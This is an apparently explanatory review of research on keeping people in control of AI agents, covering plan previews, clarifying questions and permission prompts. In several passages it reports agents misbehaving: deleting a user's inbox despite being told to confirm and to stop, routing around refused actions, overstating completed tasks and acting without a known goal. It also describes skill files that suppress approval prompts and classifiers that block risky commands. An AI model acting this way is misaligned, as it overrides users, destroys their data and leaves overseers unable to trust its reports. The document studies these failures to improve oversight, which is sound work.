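Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent inside a document editor for researchers. In the paper's walkthrough, a fictional researcher named Nora highlights a question in her notes about how agents could ask people for feedback. The agent, which uses GPT-4o and can search scientific papers, offers her several plans. The one she picks becomes a bulleted list in her document, and she can rewrite, add or delete steps as in any other list. A switch on each step assigns it to the agent or to her. She assigns the paper search to the agent but chooses the starting papers herself. If she changes a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

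Nora can run the whole plan at once or one step at a time, and the agent pauses when it reaches a step she has kept for herself. She can also correct the result of a finished step, for instance by removing irrelevant papers, before the next step uses it. If a result gives her a new idea, she can edit the rest of the plan and continue.

Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat window, both running the same agent, to work on open questions from their own projects. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat, and nobody rated the chat easier to steer. Ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent about a third of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with more than half with the chat, and they spent more time correcting that output with Cocoa. They edited 28 of the 86 steps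 in the agent's plans and reassigned 15.

In the laboratory, most participants assigned every step to the agent, some out of curiosity. Seven then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, writing and close reading. One often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea.

The study suggests that people want to keep editing a plan as results come in. It doesn't show whether they catch mistakes in time, because Feng and colleagues did not count mistakes, and a bad step in a literature search wastes little more than a few minutes. The chat window had no visible plan, so the benefit could have come from the plan, from running it step by step or from being able to edit results. Some participants who were brainstorming preferred planning one step at a time to making a full plan, because they couldn't know what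 they wanted next until they saw the last result.

### Editing good and bad plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) counted mistakes as 248 online participants did six everyday tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which acted in a simulation. Three of its draft plans had flaws and three were correct. One group could edit the plans, another could intervene while the assistant carried them out, a third could do both and a fourth neither. Participants who could edit could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those who could intervene saw each action before it ran, and could approve it, comment on it or specify a different one.

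The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also sell 5,000 dollars. The draft plan put both trades under one main step, so the assistant made the first trade and skipped the second. The table gives the percentage of participants in each group who got a correct result.

| Task | Draft plan | Neither | Intervene only | Edit only | Both |
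|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency trades | Two trades in one step | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Card payment | No step to find the full card number | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| TV repair | Unnecessary last step | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarms | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flights | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Neither kind of involvement had a significant overall effect. Editing fixed some of the currency trades, and the researchers' average rating of that plan rose from 2.0 to about 2.35 out of 5, but most participants never separated the two trades. Editing also lowered the average rating of each of the three correct plans. The alarm plan's rating fell most, from 5.0 to 4.3 among people who could only edit, and significantly fewer people ended up with the right alarms.

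A perfect plan can only stay the same or get worse, so some decline was almost certain once people started editing. He, Demartini and Gadiraju don't report which edits made the plans worse, but their study design suggests some likely explanations. The assistant took details such as times and dates from the small sub-steps, which one participant called "far, far too detailed". Someone who deleted "Get the alarm setting information" as padding would also have deleted 7:30, which was on the same line. Participants used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. They had no undo button, and they couldn't see which action a step would turn into. A small bonus for every high-quality plan may also have encouraged people to try to improve plans that needed no changes.

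The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. They called a participant's answer "calibrated" if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. On average, every group was calibrated for about half the plans, which is also the score someone would get by trusting all six drafts without reading them. Among participants who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the plan. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

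This measure scores people's trust against the text of the plan, although they were asked about the outcome. Trusting the flawed card-payment plan counted as wrong, even though it succeeded 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The perfect plan for Japan failed 94% of the time, but trusting it counted as right. The result is good evidence that people miss flaws in a plan, but weaker evidence that they can't predict how it will turn out. On a separate measure, which compared trust in the execution with the actual result, people were right about two-thirds of the time, and being able to intervene made no significant difference.

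People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans. They couldn't return to the plan once the assistant had started, so someone who noticed the missing currency trade then couldn't add a step. Cocoa lets users go back to the plan, and one participant in *Plan-Then-Execute* asked for something similar: "plan, test, observe, back to planning".

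### Explanations, rewrites and stronger models

If people can't see a plan's flaws by reading it, an explanation might help, or they could have the model rewrite the parts they doubt. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both in a preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. Thirty people judged plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional planning program that was always right. The others came from GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of those to be wrong. Each participant accepted or rejected two plans in each of four conditions.

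| Planner | Plans judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Conventional program | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 76% |
| GPT-4o with explanations | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a rewrite | 69% |

The gain from explanations is statistically significant, but we can learn little from it. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and began each one by stating whether the plan was right. Participants read the explanation before they decided, whereas with plain GPT-4o they decided first. More surprisingly, participants who read the explanations still got about one plan in eight wrong.

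For the rewrite, participants chose one of two lines, and GPT-4o redid the plan from there. Their trust was 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for plain GPT-4o, and their accuracy was slightly lower. Neither difference was significant, but higher trust with lower accuracy would be a problem if a larger study confirmed it. The same model wrote the new version, and nothing guaranteed that it was better. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may assume the model has corrected its mistakes when it revises a plan, and so check the plan less.

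GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o are now old models, and a limited search found no replication of *Plan-Then-Execute* with a stronger one. The nearest study is *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), in which thirteen people at an industry research laboratory corrected plans shown on screen as diagrams of linked steps. Ten preferred to inspect the plan thoroughly before running it, while three ran it early and used the failures to guide their edits. As the session went on, participants trusted the editing assistance more but also grew tired, and they began accepting plausible results without checking them.

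A stronger model would probably draft fewer faulty plans, which would weaken the case for having users repair them. Suppose users fix 12% of faulty plans, roughly what they managed with the currency trades, and spoil 5% of good ones, an invented figure. Editing then fixes more plans than it spoils only if more than 29% of the drafts are faulty. If only 5 of 200 drafts were faulty, users would fix fewer than one and spoil about ten.

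The best reason to show a plan is that only the user can tell whether it has the right goal. A strong model can write a flawless plan for archiving old files when the user wanted to delete them. As models improve, the preview should put the goal and its limits at the top, where the user can correct them, and keep the technical sub-steps collapsed. The agent could also check an edited plan before running it and point out, for example, that an edit has removed the time from an alarm.

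### What a list of steps leaves out

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants ended up with a perfect plan 717 times, and 235 of those plans still led to a wrong result. In nearly all of these failures, the assistant either filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A user couldn't have found either problem in the plan.

Some choices only come up once the agent is working. The plan for the Japan trip had the assistant show the user several itineraries and ask them to pick one. When the plan ran automatically, the assistant picked one itself, and its choice usually didn't match the request. Users couldn't have caught this in the preview, because the itineraries didn't exist yet. Even among participants who could intervene at that point, fewer than a quarter ended up with a correct trip.

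Other choices are defaults that the user never thought about. The flight plan's booking step mentioned the passenger's name and ID number. The assistant's command also set the class to economy, though neither the request nor the plan had mentioned a class. Most people would accept economy, but an agent could settle the baggage allowance or the refund terms in the same way. A user who hasn't thought of such a choice will find it hard to notice that the plan omits it.

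A step with harmful consequences can also sound harmless in the plan. The TV repair plan ended with "Notify the user". The assistant had no action for that, and in the sample run it submitted the repair request a second time. A step like "Delete duplicate files" might be accurate and still not warn the user that another program needs one of the copies.

An approved plan can also change after the user has stopped looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that people care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. It recommends keeping the agent's limits in place when the plan changes. If the user approved archiving files and the agent then decides to compress them and delete the originals, the approval shouldn't cover the new steps.

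### Showing the effects

An agent can often do most of the work, then show the user what would change before making the change. A coding agent can display a diff, which marks the lines it would remove and add. Many commands have a dry run, which shows what the command would do, such as which files it would delete, without doing it. A browser agent can fill in a form and stop before submitting it.

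These previews would have exposed several of the problems above. The booking form would have "economy" in one of its boxes. A list of pending transactions would contain one currency trade instead of two, and a list of pending repair requests would contain a duplicate. He, Demartini and Gadiraju similarly propose showing the predicted action next to each step of a plan so that users can see what their edits do.

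Previews of effects are most useful when the work takes many steps but produces a small change. A coding agent may take fifty actions to change six lines, and the six lines are quicker to read and closer to what the user cares about. Previews work badly when the change is too long to read, and a diff doesn't show what the agent should have changed but didn't. They also come later than a plan. If the agent has misunderstood the question, a user would rather find out from a three-line plan than after an hour of research. And the agent can't prepare some tasks without causing effects along the way. For example, a website may hold a seat or email the user before anyone presses "Submit".

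Even an exact preview can go out of date. If someone adds a file to the folder after the dry run, the real command may delete that file too. Just before it acts, the program should compare the folder with the preview and ask again if they differ, or delete only the files the user saw.

Many consequences of an agent's actions are outside its control, so a preview can only forecast them. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, propose showing users several simulated futures at each important decision. In their example, an agent suggests a flight with a one-hour connection. The preview shows a 30% risk from delays, a later flight that avoids the risk for $50 more, and another route that lands at an airport the user hadn't considered. A designer has to decide how far ahead to look, how many alternatives to show and how much detail to include. Increasing any of these gives the user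 more to take in.

He and Lim have not tested the idea on users, and they warn that a language model may invent outcomes or describe them too optimistically. Agents can also use such forecasts themselves. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that has a simulator predict the next page before it clicks "Purchase". If the predicted page contains an unexpected charge, the agent can change its plan before clicking. The prediction may also lack a charge that the real page has, so a user who sees a predicted page should be able to tell it from a real one.

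A plan and a preview of effects suit different moments in the same task. For the folder, the agent could let the user correct its one-line goal at the start. Once it has found the files, it could list all 40 with their destinations before moving any. The user would probably only skim the list, but might notice a tax return they still need.

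## Detecting ambiguity and asking the user

A user who skims a list of 40 files to archive may miss the tax return. If the agent is unsure about that file, it can ask, "This looks like last year's tax return. Archive it too?" The question takes a few seconds to read, and the agent waits for the answer, so the user can still change the outcome. A question can also expose a mistake the agent didn't know it had made. If the agent asks, "The 06:10 or the 08:05 to Leeds?", a user who wanted to go to Lincoln can correct it.

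A robot can show doubt by hesitating, and a software agent can put it into words. The agent first has to recognise that it is unsure, then decide whether the user is the right person to ask.

### What only the user knows

Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent for a later flight. The agent needs to know what "later" means, which only the traveller can explain, and the ticket number, which is in the airline's database. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* to show two ways an agent can fail. One agent asks what the traveller prefers but also asks for the ticket number, and the task stalls. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks about "later", and books the wrong flight.

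In both cases the agent wavers between several next actions, so a single measure of its uncertainty can't show which kind of doubt it has. Li and colleagues separate the two as follows:

1. A language model proposes several interpretations of the user's goal (five in their experiments).
2. For each interpretation, it estimates how probable each possible next action is.
3. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the agent asks the user.
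4. If they lead to the same actions but the agent is still unsure which to take, it checks the facts with tools that can't change anything.
5. If neither kind of doubt is large, it acts.

The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is sure of its next action:

total uncertainty = disagreement between interpretations + average uncertainty within an interpretation

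The request "book the morning train" could mean the first train of the day or the one the user usually takes. The agent would book the 06:10 under the first reading and the 08:05 under the second. If the two readings are equally likely, the total uncertainty is log 2, or about 0.69, and all of it comes from disagreement between the readings, so the agent should ask the user which train they mean.

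Suppose both readings lead to the 08:05, but the agent doesn't know whether that train has any seats left. Under either reading, it is equally likely to book the train or look for another. The total uncertainty is still 0.69, but none of it comes from disagreement between the readings. Asking the user which reading they meant wouldn't help, so the agent should check for seats.

When both kinds of doubt are large, the agent asks the user first, because the answer may determine what it needs to look up. For example, it asks whether the user wants the 06:10 or the 08:05 before checking for seats.

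Li and colleagues classified 19,022 cases of missing information in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 89.1% of them, the agent needed a fact about the world, and in 10.9% it needed something from the user. An agent that asked the user whenever it lacked information would mostly be asking for things it could look up.

With a small language model, their method raised the success rate from 17.4% to 28.2%, using about two questions and five checks per task. Questions alone gave 25.2% and checks alone 22.9%. With a stronger model, the method raised success from 37.1% to 48.2%. The "user" in these tests was a program with a fixed goal, but a real traveller may not know what they mean by "later" until they have seen the flights.

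### How much doubt justifies a question

An agent also needs a rule for when it is unsure enough to ask. It could ask whenever its confidence falls below some level, but a language model's confidence may not match how often it is right. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced KnowNo to deal with this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*. In their example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

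KnowNo turns the decision into a multiple-choice question. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help.

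For the train, with invented scores and a threshold of 0.3, the result might be:

| Reading of "book the morning train" | Score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| The first train of the day | 0.55 | Yes |
| The train the user usually takes | 0.35 | Yes |
| The cheapest train before noon | 0.10 | No |

Two readings pass, so the agent asks, "Do you want the first train, at 06:10, or your usual one, at 08:05?" If the scores had been 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, it would have booked the first train without asking.

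The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. For each past case, the program subtracts the right option's score from 1, which gives a high number when the model thought the right option unlikely. It sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

where N is the number of cases and ε is the error rate the user will accept. The threshold is 1 minus that number. With 19 past bookings and an accepted error rate of 10%, the position is 20 × 0.9, or 18. If the eighteenth number is 0.7, the threshold is 0.3. In at least 18 of the 19 bookings, then, the right reading scored 0.3 or more. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases, which took them between 1.5 and 4 hours to label.

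In return, the method gives a guarantee:

P(the right option passes the threshold) ≥ 1 − ε

If the person always chooses correctly when asked, the robot succeeds at least as often as its target rate. This guarantee holds even when the model's scores are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E, regardless of their content. With that model, KnowNo still met its target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

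The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose a company calibrates its booking agent on commuters, and then families start using it to plan holidays. For them, the right reading of "the morning train" might often score below 0.3. The agent would then book the wrong train more than 10% of the time, and the method would not detect the problem. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model describes everything relevant, and that the robot can carry out the step it chooses.

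Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average. An agent could be right about 90% of all bookings but wrong about most overnight bookings.

A robot may also have to ask many questions to meet the target. Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot asked for help in two-thirds of cases. It chose the right plan in 87% of cases with help and 62% without. A robot sorting three food items asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so everyday requests should need fewer questions. A simpler method, which kept adding options until their scores reached a set total, asked even more often.

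KnowNo also doesn't distinguish between uncertainty that only the user can resolve and uncertainty that the agent could resolve itself. If two trains pass the threshold because the agent doesn't know which of them runs on Sundays, the agent asks the user, whereas with Li and colleagues' method it would check the timetable.

### Acting without knowing the task

Neither method helps if an agent doesn't use it, and agents often carry on without the information they need. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested this by taking situations from the middle of simulated tasks and replacing the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see its earlier actions, the current situation and the available actions, and the instructions explicitly allowed it to ask a question instead of acting.

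| Responses that took an action | Household chores (ALFWorld) | Science tasks (ScienceWorld) | Online shopping (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol asked for the missing task in all its other responses. Some models acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway.

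In the household chores, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when there was an obvious next step, such as opening a cupboard it had just reached while holding an object, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place. So it asked mainly when the next step was unclear, even though the purpose of the work was unknown in both cases.

A single action in these tests could be harmless, and someone who read the earlier actions might guess the goal. For example, a person who has chosen a size and a colour on a product page probably means to buy the product. But an agent that can't see the request can't check that this is the right product, and the purchase may be hard to undo.

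Liu and colleagues suggest that training contributes to the problem. A model that learns from recorded tasks can often predict the next action from the situation alone, without using the goal. During this kind of training, seven models came to pay less attention to the task description and more to the current situation, and became more likely to repeat a recorded action after the researchers had swapped in a task it didn't suit. In one case, a model that had learnt to restate its task before acting wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer. A user who read only the restatement would have thought the agent had understood the task.

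Requests usually leave out only part of the task. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five recent models in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, for 20,160 runs in total. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked for clarification in about 9% to 11% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The harness affected this rate more than the model did, which suggests that developers can get agents to ask more often without waiting for a better model.

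With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of tasks. When the instructions omitted the goal, they completed only 13.8%, so the user would see that something had gone wrong. When the instructions omitted a constraint, agents completed 77.5% of tasks but obeyed the constraint in only 4.7% of runs. In that case the task looks finished, so the user has no obvious reason to check it.

The 4.7% is a little unfair to the agents, because they couldn't know an unstated rule, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools that broke it. The ambiguous version, where the instructions mentioned the rule but left its scope unclear, is a better test. Agents complied in 46.6% of those runs, compared with 98.7% when the rule was clear.

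Huang and colleagues left the agents' questions unanswered. They estimated the effect of answering them by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's average result under full instructions. By this estimate, answers would raise the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when a constraint was missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints. Until that changes, users should state constraints such as "don't spend more than €60" at the start.

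### When in the task to ask

A user's answer helps less once the agent has done work that depends on it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by removing a piece of information from each request and supplying it after the agent had completed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The table shows how often at least one of an agent's three attempts succeeded on a set of short tool-use tasks.

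| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. In a set of programming tasks, learning about a constraint still helped at 90%. Each column covers only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the exact percentages matter less than the steep early drop for goals.

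Gulati and colleagues also let three models ask questions at any point, over 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, which is too late for a question about the goal. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

An agent can't ask every question at the start, because it sometimes doesn't yet know that there is a choice. If two trains leave at 08:05 by different routes, for example, it finds this out only when it opens the timetable. It should then ask the user which one to take before booking either.

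### Pausing where the choice belongs to the user

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied such choices with blind and low-vision people, who often can't see the options an agent passes over. Four participants used a browser agent for everyday tasks for a week. One asked it for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavours tied for the lowest price but had different ratings, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others.

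The agent reported finishing 484 tasks but had done only 189 of them correctly. In 182 others, the user hadn't specified a detail and the agent chose for them, for example by accepting a default travel class or picking one of several equally cheap hotels. The rest were plain errors. In interviews, the researchers found that participants hadn't known about the other options in 95% of the cases where the agent had acted without asking. A sighted user could have seen those options on the screen, but only by watching at the right moment.

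Morae is an agent designed to pause at such choices. At each step, it checks whether several options fit the request and whether the request leaves out something important. If either is true, it keeps looking until it has gathered enough information for the user to decide. It then pauses and creates a small form that lists the options, so the user can compare the flavours and ratings and pick one.

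Peng and colleagues tested it on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. They counted a pause as correct only if it came at exactly the step that human reviewers had marked. Precision is the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, and recall is the share of necessary pauses that it made.

| Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Told to pause when a choice was unclear | 60.0% | 18.6% |
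| Questioned itself at the first step only | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Questioned itself at every step | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 59.7% | 69.8% |

When the agent was only told to pause if a choice was unclear, it missed four out of five necessary pauses. When it questioned itself at every step, it caught many more, but two-thirds of its pauses were wrong, often because it stopped before it had enough information to show the user. Morae did better because it planned which actions to finish before pausing, but it still missed three in ten necessary pauses, and two in five of its pauses were wrong. It also succeeded less often than Operator on tasks that needed no pause (44.8% against 55.5%).

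Ten other blind and low-vision people then tried nine tasks with each of three agents.

| | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Seconds per task | 56 | 87 | 129 |

Morae is built on TaxyAI, an open-source agent. All ten participants preferred Morae, although it was the slowest. Morae also played a sound for each action and confirmed results, so the pauses may not account for the whole improvement. Participants disagreed about how often an agent should stop. One was happy to let it continue alone but thought others would want more pauses, and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted to see how confident the agent was in the options it suggested.

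### Keeping a list of possible goals

Morae looks for ambiguity anew at each step. An agent could instead keep a list of what the user might want and update it after every message. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) built GOOD, an agent that does this. Suppose someone asks it to "buy cake ingredients", then says the cake should be vanilla and serve 12, and adds in answer to a question that it must contain no dairy. Much like the robot that inferred what a person was cooking, a language model revises its candidate sets of goals with each message. It also ranks them.

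To rank them, the model compares two sets at a time and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two winning points and the loser two losing points. If both are equally likely, each gets one winning point, and if both are equally unlikely, each gets one losing point. A set's score is

winning points ÷ (winning points + losing points)

If "vanilla, for 12, no dairy" wins three comparisons and loses one, it scores 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. The agent acts on a set if its score is high and based on enough comparisons, and it can ask the user about the others.

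Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the right answer was among the candidates, comparing pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely candidate did so about 60% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, comparing pairs was right only a third of the time, no better than the other methods. Ranking can't make up for a missing candidate, but KnowNo's "option not listed here" gives the model a way to signal that the right answer may be missing.

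In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, at least one version of GOOD did as well as or better than agents without a goal list, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models played the users and did most of the scoring.

People can read the list, so it could be useful to them even where it doesn't improve the agent's choices. A user who sees "vanilla cake, for 12, contains butter" can fix the problem before the agent buys anything, even if the agent had no doubt about the butter. Ma and colleagues suggest letting people correct the goals directly but leave it to future work.

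### Missed questions and needless ones

How often an agent asks questions is a poor measure of its judgment, because an agent that always asks never misses an ambiguity. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore also reports how often an agent decides correctly whether to ask, across both vague and clear instructions. An agent trained to ask did so for 85.6% of vague instructions and made the correct decision in 83.95% of all cases. Other methods with similar asking rates differed considerably in how often they decided correctly. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much each question improves the result, so an agent that asks too much also scores worse.

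These measures treat all mistakes alike, but the right decision depends on what a mistake would cost. A simple rule is to ask when

chance of being wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

In the train example, the most likely reading scores 0.55. If that score is accurate, the agent has a 45% chance of being wrong when it books the first train. On a €60 ticket with no refund, the expected loss is €27. If avoiding an interruption is worth about €1 to the user, the agent should ask. If the user can change the ticket for free and fixing a mistake takes only €2 worth of effort, the expected loss is €0.90, and the agent might as well book the train and tell the user immediately. A fixed threshold would give the same answer in both cases because the scores are the same. A developer could adapt KnowNo by setting a lower maximum error rate for purchases that the user can't undo.

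However, the downside of asking a question depends on what the user has already been asked. Someone who has answered ten pointless questions may answer the eleventh without reading it, and permission prompts can have the same effect. An agent that asks about everything could therefore get worse answers to the questions that matter, so it should look up whatever it can first and ask about related choices together.

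No rule of this kind catches a misreading the agent is sure about. If the agent gives "the first train of the day" a score of 0.97, only that reading passes, and it books the 06:10 even if the user meant the 08:05. The agent should still state its reading before it pays: "Booking the first train, at 06:10."

Users may also walk away, and an agent that asks a question after they leave may sit idle until they return. The best time to ask about the goal is therefore right after the request, when the user is still at the screen and the answer is most useful. If a question comes up later, the agent can continue with work that every interpretation of the request requires, such as comparing fares or filling in the passenger's name, and wait for an answer before booking.

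## Asking for approval before irreversible steps

Besides asking questions when it doesn't know what the user wants, an agent may need permission for an action it has already chosen. Suppose an agent tidying a folder finds 12 files that look like duplicates and prepares a command to delete them. A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse that command before it runs. If the user can't recover the files afterwards, the prompt is their last chance to prevent the deletion. The prompt works only if it appears at the right moment and the user reads it.

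### Leaving the decision to the agent

The simplest approach is to tell the agent to ask before doing anything serious, but it may not ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Such an instruction is only text that the model takes into account, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

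Other text can also cancel the instruction. Many agents load "skills", reusable instruction files for jobs such as publishing a new version of a program, which people copy from one another. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million English skills for lines that reduce a person's control over the agent, and estimate that about one skill in seventeen contains such a line. Some lines tell the agent to proceed without asking the user or to keep going until the job is done. Others tell it to add an option such as "--yes", which answers a command's confirmation prompt in advance. About 70% of these control-reducing lines apply in all circumstances.

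Most people who wrote lines that loosen oversight probably just wanted a job to run without stopping. Lines that add oversight were more common than lines that loosen it in the sample that Sanko and Tian labelled by hand. However, skills that run shell commands, install packages or use administrator rights were more likely to loosen oversight than other skills with as much text about oversight. Copying spreads the problem, since 2.4% of the skill families with loosening lines account for half of all the copies. Two open-source scanners found at most 46% of the loosening lines, because they look for attacks, which these lines don't contain. The study counted instructions and did not measure how often agents follow them, so it can't show how many approval questions users have missed.

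### Rules and classifiers

The program that runs the agent can enforce a rule regardless of the model's output. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can mark commands, folders and websites as "allow", "ask" or "deny". By default, Claude Code used to require approval for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Fixed rules are better at matching a command's wording than its effect. A rule that allows "python" commands also allows a Python program that empties a folder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and that almost all of those users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run any code.

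Yan instead tried attaching rules to consequences: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. A language model reads each tool's name and description and labels what the tool can do. On 100 unseen tools, its main label agreed with human labels 90% of the time, but its full set of labels agreed only 69% of the time. The model labels each tool rather than each call, so a general file-management tool gets the same label whether the agent is renaming a file or deleting it.

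A classifier can judge the individual call. In August 2026, Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, under the name "auto mode". *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a set of published notes, and Anthropic's own pages describe the process:

1. The program applies the user's rules first, so a "deny" rule always blocks.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder.
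3. A second model reviews everything else and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.
4. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier does not see the agent's own explanations or the content of web pages, so a hostile page can't address it directly.

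### When a step is irreversible

The harm a command can do depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is much worse if there is no backup. The command "git reset --hard" returns a project to its last saved version, which is harmless if the developer has just saved but can otherwise destroy a day's work. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks for unsaved changes before it classifies the command. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private site, because a company can't take back code that strangers have copied.

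Some steps can also be undone only for a limited time. A deleted file may stay in the recycle bin for a month, but the user can't recover it once the bin is emptied. A step is reversible only if the user is likely to notice a mistake while it can still be undone.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23% never would. But 82% were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled or isolated environment. An agent that follows the same approval rule for every deletion will ask too often in such an environment and may not ask often enough outside it.

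### What the prompt shows

When a program asks for approval, it has to describe the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py", like "cleanup.sh" earlier, looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, actions went through automatically, sometimes because users had turned prompts off rather than answer hundreds in a session.

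In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48% of respondents said they read approval requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee found the requests all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring." But 77% checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or extra privileges, and 64% did so when it was unexpected. People seem to decide how carefully to check a request from what it displays, and one that displays "python3 setup.py" gives them no reason to check more carefully.

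The user's answer can be unclear too. Another interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. A user who refuses to let an agent delete 12 files might object to deleting those files or to deleting anything, so the prompt should let the user choose between these answers. It could also let the user change the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which have one check for simple approval and another that lets a person change the details before the action runs.

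### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic supported its switch to auto mode with data showing that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate proves little by itself, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% rejection rate for plans, but someone may reject a plan just to change a detail.

The company's controlled study is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew that they were under evaluation but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, whereas auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).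 Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

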